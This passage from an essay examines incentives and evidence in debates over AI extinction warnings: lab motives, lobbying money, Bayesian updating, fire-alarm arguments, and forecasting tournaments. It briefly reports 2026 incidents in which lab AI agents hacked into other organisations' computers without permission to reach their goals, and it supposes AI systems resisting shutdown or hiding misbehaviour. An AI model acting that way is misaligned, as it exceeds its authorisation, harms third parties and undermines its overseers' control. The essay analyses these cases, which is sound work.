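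Another reply is that most of the executives who could profit from talk of doom have avoided it. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, collected their statements in late 2024. Elon Musk was then the only current head of a giant technology company to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. The pattern has since weakened, as Gulf News reported that several executives had endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons by September 2026.

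Some people also gave the warning before they had an AI company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He became more optimistic as the company grew. In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in September 2024 he wrote a long essay about the future that didn't mention extinction.

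A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter offered a less flattering explanation for the same dates. OpenAI began as an organisation devoted to safe AI, so Altman may have played up the danger while that brought in money and support, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. The newsletter's writer largely agreed that someone could have exploited the fear this way, but guessed that Altman was sincere in 2015, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Altman's public statements fit both explanations. It would help to compare when many executives issued warnings with when their companies were raising money.

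The claim that extinction warnings are marketing is least convincing when the people giving them have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio turned down the big technology companies and still became a prominent voice for the warnings. The worried researchers in AI Impacts' surveys answered anonymously, and few of them seem to have worked at frontier labs. Their answers are hard to see as advertising, though they could still be mistaken or copied from other people.

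### Do the labs want rules that shut out their rivals?

The other common charge against the labs is that they spread fear to get regulation that suits them, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose, for illustration, that a new law required every AI developer to buy safety audits costing $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audits, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close.

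Some rules would exclude certain rivals no matter how rich they were. Several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so a law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out every open-weight model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, said on the *All-In* podcast in September 2026 that open-source AI was the campaigners' ultimate target.

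In The Batch, Ng likewise writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source developers. He adds that regulation creates customers for businesses that help AI companies comply, and he accuses a prominent supporter of California's SB-1047 of having this conflict of interest. Ng also discloses that he strongly favours open source.

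The labs' accusers can cite some of the labs' own proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies coordinate on the pace of AI development. He also discussed a government waiver from competition law, and regulation for developers that wouldn't join voluntarily. A company that is already ahead could benefit from a pace that everyone has to keep, but it could also lose, since a slower pace delays the products its investors are paying for.

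Most labs, however, have fought binding rules when a legislature was close to passing them. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed SB-1047. Their opposition is weaker evidence against regulatory capture than it seems, because the bill's duties fell on the developers of the largest models, and a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have had good reason to oppose it. A better test is whether the labs support rules that bind only companies like themselves, or mainly rules that would also restrict start-ups and open-weight developers.

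Even proof of regulatory capture wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary. When American towns closed bars on Sundays, Baptists approved for religious reasons and bootleggers because it sent them customers. The economist Bruce Yandle used this example to explain why some regulations attract both moral and commercial support. Whether Sunday drinking did any harm didn't depend on who profited from the ban. Restricting open-weight models might likewise enrich Anthropic, protect the public, or do both.

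### What do people gain by dismissing the warnings?

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it thought would hold the industry back. Under American law, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Fortune (2025). Its founders were copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

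The fund and its affiliates reported raising $50.8 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). But the organisation told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting affiliated nonprofits as well as super PACs. One of these nonprofits, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't fully check the claim.

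Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April that the fund had more than $51 million. By June the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending. So the two partners had supplied more than half of the money raised. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that the main fund still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to two affiliates.

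The donors want lighter regulation of every kind, and Bloomberg Government describes voters who worry about electricity bills and jobs, so not all of this money is spent on denying the risk of extinction. Still, a politician who takes that risk seriously is likely to support rules that these donors oppose. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

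Whether the people warning about extinction or their opponents have more money depends on what we count. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised about seven times as much in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the six organisations in the table. Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical safety research was about three times what Leading the Future reported, but researchers can't spend those grants on election advertising.

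At OpenAI, Altman signed the 2023 statement about extinction, while Brockman helps to fund the campaign against stricter rules. This makes it difficult to tell what "the industry" wants people to believe. A company may benefit if investors think it is powerful and legislators think it is harmless. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him and asked him to tone down his warnings. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which The Obsolete Newsletter cites, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

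Other sceptics have less obvious interests. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can't currently do any of these. AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and people would have many chances to intervene before that changed. The paper also argues that making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms.

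Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president of Google, which is a reason to examine his motives. But rules about surveillance and disinformation could cost Google money sooner than rules about superintelligence, so the essay is an odd way to protect his employer. His three co-authors work at universities, but academics can also have a stake in the dispute, because research on extinction competes with research on present harms for grants and attention.

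### Politicians, authors and journalists

A politician can gain by raising the alarm or by dismissing it. In The Batch, Ng mocks the legislator who tells voters that he will save them from extinction while his callous colleagues do nothing. A legislator who dismisses the warnings can present himself as the defender of jobs and American technology, and may receive help from Leading the Future. It isn't clear that voters reward either position. Axios reported in July 2026 that no candidates were definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

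Kuran and Sunstein describe how politicians, campaigners and journalists can help one another. A pressure group gives information to members of Congress, who hold a hearing at which the group testifies. Journalists report the hearing, citizens call their representatives, and Congress passes a law that gives the group new chances for publicity. The sequence is the same whether the group wants more regulation or less. Companies that wanted to limit lawsuits, for instance, publicised a few cases in which juries had awarded enormous damages.

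Readers seldom know where a story came from. Kuran and Sunstein mention journalism students at the University of Tennessee who sent newspapers a press release from a group that didn't exist. Most papers ignored it, but many printed the story without checking, and one added invented details. Tallinn's $783,000 for AI journalism raises a subtler worry, because a funder can increase the amount of reporting on a subject without editing any of it. The extra coverage corrects an omission if newspapers were neglecting AI, but if they were already covering it heavily, it makes the danger seem more familiar than the evidence warrants.

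Authors gain from both positions. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book that predicts extinction, and Pinker's doubts reach more people because his books have sold well. People who study the incentives also have books to promote. Serazio mentions his latest book in his essay on AI's sales pitch, and the Obsolete Newsletter article that defended the warnings opens with an announcement of its author's book.

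### How much should a listener discount an interested speaker?

A speaker's motive matters much more when she asks people to take her word for something than when she gives an argument they can check. If Agüera y Arcas says that AI depends on people for electricity, a reader can consider how long that will remain true without knowing who pays him. If an executive says she has seen frightening results inside her company, outsiders have only her word for it, and they should ask what she gains by saying so. Neither speaker's motive changes the danger itself. Ng ends his list of bad incentives by admitting that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. The Obsolete Newsletter also says that a conflict of interest isn't enough to discredit anyone.

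A short calculation shows how much a motive should count. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain danger is serious, which means odds of 1 to 9. Then she hears a warning. She should multiply the odds by this ratio:

chance that the speaker would warn if the danger were serious ÷ chance that the speaker would warn if it were not

An executive whose warnings make her company look more powerful might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 per cent. An engineer who would lose her job for giving the same warning might do so 40 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 5 per cent if it were not. Her ratio is 8, so the same starting odds become 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. The same reasoning applies to dismissals.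 All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of saying it if the danger is serious | Chance of saying it if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains by warning | "It is dangerous" | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Engineer who loses by warning | "It is dangerous" | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| Chip maker who gains by dismissing | "It is safe" | 80% | 95% | 9% |
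| Safety researcher who loses by dismissing | "It is safe" | 5% | 30% | 2% |

The chip maker's reassurance barely changes the estimate, because he would probably have given it anyway. The safety researcher risks her grant and her friendships by calling the danger baseless, so her statement should reassure people much more. Silence can also be informative. If the executive has the chance to warn and doesn't, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent.

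Someone who gives something up to speak out can still be wrong. The engineer might be like the anti-nuclear activist, sincerely convinced because everyone around her is. Suppose there were a 20 per cent chance that people in her circle would come to believe in the danger and speak up even if it were not serious. Her ratio would then drop from 8 to 2, and the listener's estimate from 47 per cent to 18, although she has given up just as much. The same correction applies to a sceptic who defies her employer but has only discussed the question with other sceptics.

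Listeners can also easily misjudge what a speaker has given up. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked a sum that he could state. Other people who resign lose a salary but gain an audience, and perhaps a job at an organisation that Tallinn or Coefficient Giving supports. If a researcher who stays at Anthropic posts a warning of extinction, the same post may please her colleagues, alarm the company's investors and lower the value of her own shares. A listener who can't tell whether a speaker gains or loses overall has no reason to prefer the executive's ratio to the engineer's, and will learn more from the speaker's reasons than from the speaker's decision to speak.

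## What evidence could test the warnings before a catastrophe?

A listener who can't tell why people are warning or reassuring her may prefer to look for evidence about AI itself. But no safe experiment can settle whether AI would kill everyone, and if it did, nobody would be left to record the result. The only direct observation so far is that humanity has survived. How much this shows depends on what each side expected to have happened by now.

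### How much do quiet years show?

Suppose a listener can't decide between two views. On the first, AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. On the second, it has no chance at all. She thinks each view is 50 per cent likely to be right, and then five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 100 per cent on the second view and 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, on the first. Her belief in the first view should therefore fall to

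0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1.00) ≈ 47 per cent.

Statisticians call this way of revising a belief Bayesian updating. At the same rate, she would need 109 quiet years before her belief fell to 10 per cent.

Naming a deadline, as Evan Hubinger did, doesn't make a warning much easier to test if the stated probability is low. If a listener starts out evenly split between a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and no chance, a decade without catastrophe only lowers her confidence in the warning from 50 per cent to 47. If he had said 90 per cent, the same decade would have lowered it to 9. A forecaster can reduce the risk of embarrassment by choosing a low number, but his audience will then learn little by waiting.

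Quiet years may provide no evidence, because the danger may begin only above some level of capability. If so, a quiet year has a 100 per cent chance under both views until AI reaches that level, and the listener's belief stays at exactly 50 per cent until then. The blogger titotal makes a related point about death statistics in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology.

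This makes it easy for people who fear extinction to say, year after year, that the dangerous level lies just ahead. They could avoid the suspicion that they keep moving it by describing the level in advance, so that everybody would know when years without a catastrophe began to count as evidence against them. Sceptics are tempted to argue that no catastrophe will come because none has come yet, an argument mentioned in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey that sets out to rebut the sceptics. That argument works against anyone who confidently expected a disaster by now, but hardly against anyone else.

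### What would each side have predicted?

Smaller events can provide more evidence if one side expects them more than the other does. Suppose people who accept the warnings see a 90 per cent chance that some AI system will resist being shut down within the next three years, and sceptics see a 50 per cent chance. If it happens, a listener who gave the warnings a 50 per cent chance of being right should raise that to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), about 64 per cent. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), about 17 per cent. The table keeps the 90 per cent fixed and varies what the sceptics expected.

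| Chance that sceptics gave the misbehaviour | Listener's belief in the warnings if it happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

If sceptics and those who believe the warnings thought an AI system equally likely to misbehave in a test, seeing it misbehave supports neither side, however frightening the behaviour is. If sceptics put the chance at 50 per cent and believers were almost certain, good behaviour is more informative than misbehaviour. Someone who hears about every AI system that misbehaves, but never about the ones that passed the same test, will end up too worried.

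The result depends heavily on the sceptics' figure, which they rarely write down beforehand. After the event, someone who believes the warnings can say sceptics had called such behaviour impossible, and a sceptic can say she expected it all along. Both may be sincere, since people easily misremember how surprised they were.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes trying to get predictions from a panel of famous researchers at a conference. Most of them agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a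 high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Programs then got 50 to 60 per cent of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 per cent within the two years. A few months later the best score had risen to perhaps 70 per cent, so the prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't rest on any model of progress. The panellists may also have stayed silent because they disliked being quoted. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was in the room, and Yudkowsky jokes that they all knew Hassabis would set his company to work on anything they named.

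Alexander held Steven Pinker to a similar standard by quoting Pinker's old doubts about language models. Alexander concluded that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

Pinker's failed predictions bear on only one step of the case for extinction. Suppose a reader puts the chance that somebody builds superhuman AI at 40 per cent and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10 per cent, which makes the overall chance 4 per cent. If Pinker's failed predictions persuade her to raise the first number to 80 per cent, the overall chance doubles to 8 per cent. Her second number stays at 10 per cent, because a model's ability to do arithmetic is little evidence of what goals a much more powerful system would have.

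### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, frontier labs' own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered other organisations' computers without permission, some during tests of their hacking skills. The incidents soon became a standard example in arguments about the warnings.

People who fear extinction see such incidents as a small version of what the warnings describe. An agent broke into somebody else's computer because this helped it reach its goal, even though its makers did not want it to. A more capable agent with the same disposition would be harder to catch.

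A sceptic can accept all of this and see a familiar kind of security failure. Engineers had built agents that were good at breaking into computers and had not contained them properly. Nobody died, and the companies found out what had happened and could fix it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an earlier, more general version of this argument, that AI systems will probably fail in ways short of extinction first and that developers will learn from those failures. They think relying on this is dangerous. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among the three objections they consider most popular.

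The table suggests that, in judging such an incident, the agent's instructions matter more than the damage it did. If both sides would have given a 90 per cent chance that an agent told to practise hacking would eventually hack the wrong target, the break-in should not change anyone's view. Many sceptics would have given a much lower chance that an agent doing office work would break into another company to finish it, so a listener's view should change more if that happened.

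The number of independent pieces of evidence also matters. Suppose a listener hears of four incidents, each 1.8 times as likely if the warnings are right as if they are wrong (90 per cent against 50). If the incidents are independent, her belief in the warnings should rise from 50 per cent to about 91. If all four came from one flaw in how companies set up their tests, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and her belief should rise only to about 64. Newspapers and social media make it easy to overcount evidence, because one break-in can produce hundreds of stories.

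The two sides could still make the next few years informative by predicting whether the number of such incidents will rise or fall. People who think that companies learn from small failures should expect fewer as safeguards improve. People who think that capable agents are inherently hard to control should expect more. A rise and a fall can't both count in favour of the warnings, though some in the second group might argue that a fall would be just as worrying because it could mean that agents had learned to hide. If a rise should increase a listener's belief in the warnings, the absence of one has to reduce it, at least slightly.

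### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky argued in his October 2017 essay that no event before AGI arrives will settle the matter for everybody. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the essay's conclusion that people can either act despite their uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much.

The essay starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each participant had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one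 would have responded in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky says he has read a number of replications and that the effect is blatant.

He thinks the students stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish, and that each mistook the others' forced calm for real calm. Grace (2021), in a reply to the essay, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, in which people simply don't see smoke as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. The silence is a reputational cascade under the first explanation and an informational cascade under the second.

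Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by removing the embarrassment of reacting to a possible fire. He can't remember an alarm that turned out to signal a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door. But an alarm creates common knowledge, so people can all walk out without looking scared. He argues that AI has produced plenty of smoke and will produce more, but that somebody will always be able to explain it away.

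Even the people closest to an invention often can't tell how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both inventions did arrive, and Yudkowsky grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. The examples are therefore better evidence against being confident about when AGI will arrive than for expecting it soon.

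AI's achievements are ambiguous evidence too. Some people once expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks the main lesson was that chess was easier. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because its methods were more general. But he admits that nobody has observed many civilizations developing AI, so there is no data on how soon AGI usually follows a victory at Go.

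Yudkowsky also looked at what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. They said they would need to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their work difficult, or talk with a system that seemed intelligent. He thought all three signs would come too late to be useful. A reader of the essay later commented that ChatGPT already seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether AGI had arrived. Such chatbots have since impressed many people, and researchers still disagree about how close AGI is, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

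His claim about embarrassment has held up less well. He wrote that there would never be a time before the end when it was clear that people could talk about AGI as imminent without fear of looking stupid or frightened. AI company employees publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 without agreement about the evidence or a single event that everyone accepted as an alarm. The fear remains, but it has shrunk a good deal without such an event.

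### Do people wait for an alarm?

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, including the idea that people play down dangers to avoid looking afraid. But she doubts that fire alarms work as he describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people sitting with actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

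Grace thinks people have a mixture of reasons for leaving a building when a fire alarm goes off. The noise is unbearable, or the university police will be annoyed if they stay, or the alarm has woken them up. The alarm also gives them a reason they can point to. Grace would feel silly searching her house for a fire because she thought she smelled smoke, but less silly if an alarm had gone off. She sees the same effect in conversations about AI, where it is easier to mention a startling new model or a survey of researchers than to say that AI seems scary. Each new piece of evidence like this makes concern slightly more respectable, so people don't have to wait for one that convinces everybody at once.

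Grace finds the same gradual pattern in other dangers. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several national bans seem to have followed, but small groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew until a conference met at Asilomar in California, though some colleagues remained opposed throughout. The closest thing to an alarm she can think of is the bombing of Hiroshima. Even then, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

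If Grace is right, the ambiguity of each sign matters less than Yudkowsky suggests, because enough weak, independent signs can add up to strong evidence. But her examples are mostly dangers that scientists could measure as they grew. A danger that appears only above some level of capability would be harder to track this way.

She also points out that people design a fire alarm in advance, when nobody is frightened, and decide then how much smoke should set it off and what everyone should do when it rings. Someone can do the same by saying they aren't worried about a little smoke but will leave if the alarm sounds. A lab could likewise commit in writing to stop training a model that fails a particular test. Its managers would then be following a rule and wouldn't have to appear more frightened than their competitors.

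An alarm can prompt people to act without being accurate. Grace remarks that the fire alarm in a student residence is no better than a random person at judging whether burnt toast needs the fire brigade, and repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore it. She also suggests that news of Stephen Hawking's concern about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because it changed what people could say without embarrassment. The news added no evidence about AI beyond the fact that a famous physicist was worried.

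We also can't tell which dangers are real from people's fear of looking afraid. Grace asks readers whether shame explains why they are relaxed about soil loss, chemicals in paint, spiders, and the conspiracy theory that Democratic elites drink children's blood. The same social pressure discourages people from worrying about each of them.

### Can a p(doom) be wrong?

No single outcome can refute a probability between zero and 100 per cent. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance also gives survival a 90 per cent chance, so survival wouldn't prove them wrong. Weather forecasters face the same problem with any one forecast, but they make thousands, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when they said 10 per cent.

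The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such check exists for extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

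The third way is to point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record would reveal little about how well someone forecasts very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. A judge would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better. The second could therefore exaggerate the chance of rare disasters ten-thousandfold throughout her career without anyone noticing.

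A p(doom) can also mislead because people interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her own figure of 15 per cent as a sign of optimism. How the question is asked can matter even more. In one survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among experts, because most of them had already thought about the question.

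The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times in September 2026 that predictions are guesses, and she has written that estimates of the danger are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts a figure of 30.5 per cent with figures of 2.1 and 0.38 per cent, but these differ partly because they are for different outcomes and periods. The first is nine forecasters' estimate of the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200. The second is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the third is for extinction by 2100.

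Narayanan and Kapoor's critics defend the use of extinction probabilities without claiming that the numbers are precise. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly somebody believes something and doesn't have to be based on past cases. On that view, a legislator who ignores extinction is also acting on a probability, one close to zero, and she can't justify hers by counting cases either. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

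They anticipate part of this by arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom, because a democratic government has to be able to explain its reasons. That is a political principle, and somebody who considers extinction far worse than an unnecessary law could reasonably put the burden elsewhere. Their criticism of the numbers is strong, and it applies to very low estimates as much as to high ones. It is weaker against the warnings themselves, which also contain claims about how AI systems will behave that people can check without relying on anyone's p(doom).

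Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer milestones, if the milestones are meaningful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it was uninformative, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

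The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, was the most thorough attempt to resolve the disagreement by argument. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts, explained them, debated them in teams and revised them, and could earn money by persuading others.

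The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters.

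Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some participants later blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for comments, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates had anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

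About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to a reader who studied the report, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction, so their median is a poor guide to experts in general.

Better discussions might not have helped much, because the two sides expected similar things in the near future. The organisers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-term indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. As in the first row of the table, an event that both sides consider equally likely can't bring their views closer.

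For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people from the two extremes of opinion. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. They found none that would settle much of their disagreement. The participants expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

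By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
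| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent. The same improvements in language models probably led to all four, so the true figure may be closer to the 2 to 4 from a single outcome.

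The experts' lead also disappears when we include all the resolved questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which was a good guess about AI but not about hydrogen.

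The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but they found almost no relationship between how accurate forecasters were and how much they worried about AI. Short-term accuracy might still matter if the organisers could measure it over a longer period, and many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he does, that would clearly support the experts' view of how fast AI advances, but the two groups could still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

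## Why did the warnings of 2023 lose influence by 2025, and do false alarms make people stop listening?

Governments changed their position much faster than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who barely changed their views in four months of argument. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, at a follow-up summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, although nobody had shown in the meantime that advanced AI was safe.

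### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The pause letter of March 2023 helped make AI an urgent subject for politicians. On 16 May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning that AI threatened humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

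Governments were acting by the autumn. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report safety tests of their largest models, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later. Vice-President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, argued that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Politicians could therefore support "AI safety" without believing that AI might kill everyone, which made their support broad but easy to withdraw.

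Two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no example. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him had links to effective altruism, and many people in the technology industry concluded that the movement had almost destroyed a valuable company because it feared the company's product. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted because of concerns about product safety, but by then the other explanation had spread. The movement's reputation was already poor when Altman was dismissed. On the day the Bletchley summit ended, a New York jury had convicted one of the movement's biggest donors, the cryptocurrency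 entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Politicians who repeated the warnings now risked being associated with the fraud and the boardroom dispute, although neither was evidence about what AI will do.

The next setback came in California, where the legislature passed SB-1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and was meant to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules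 based on more evidence. No AI system had yet caused a disaster of the kind the bill described, so its supporters could offer only forecasts as evidence.

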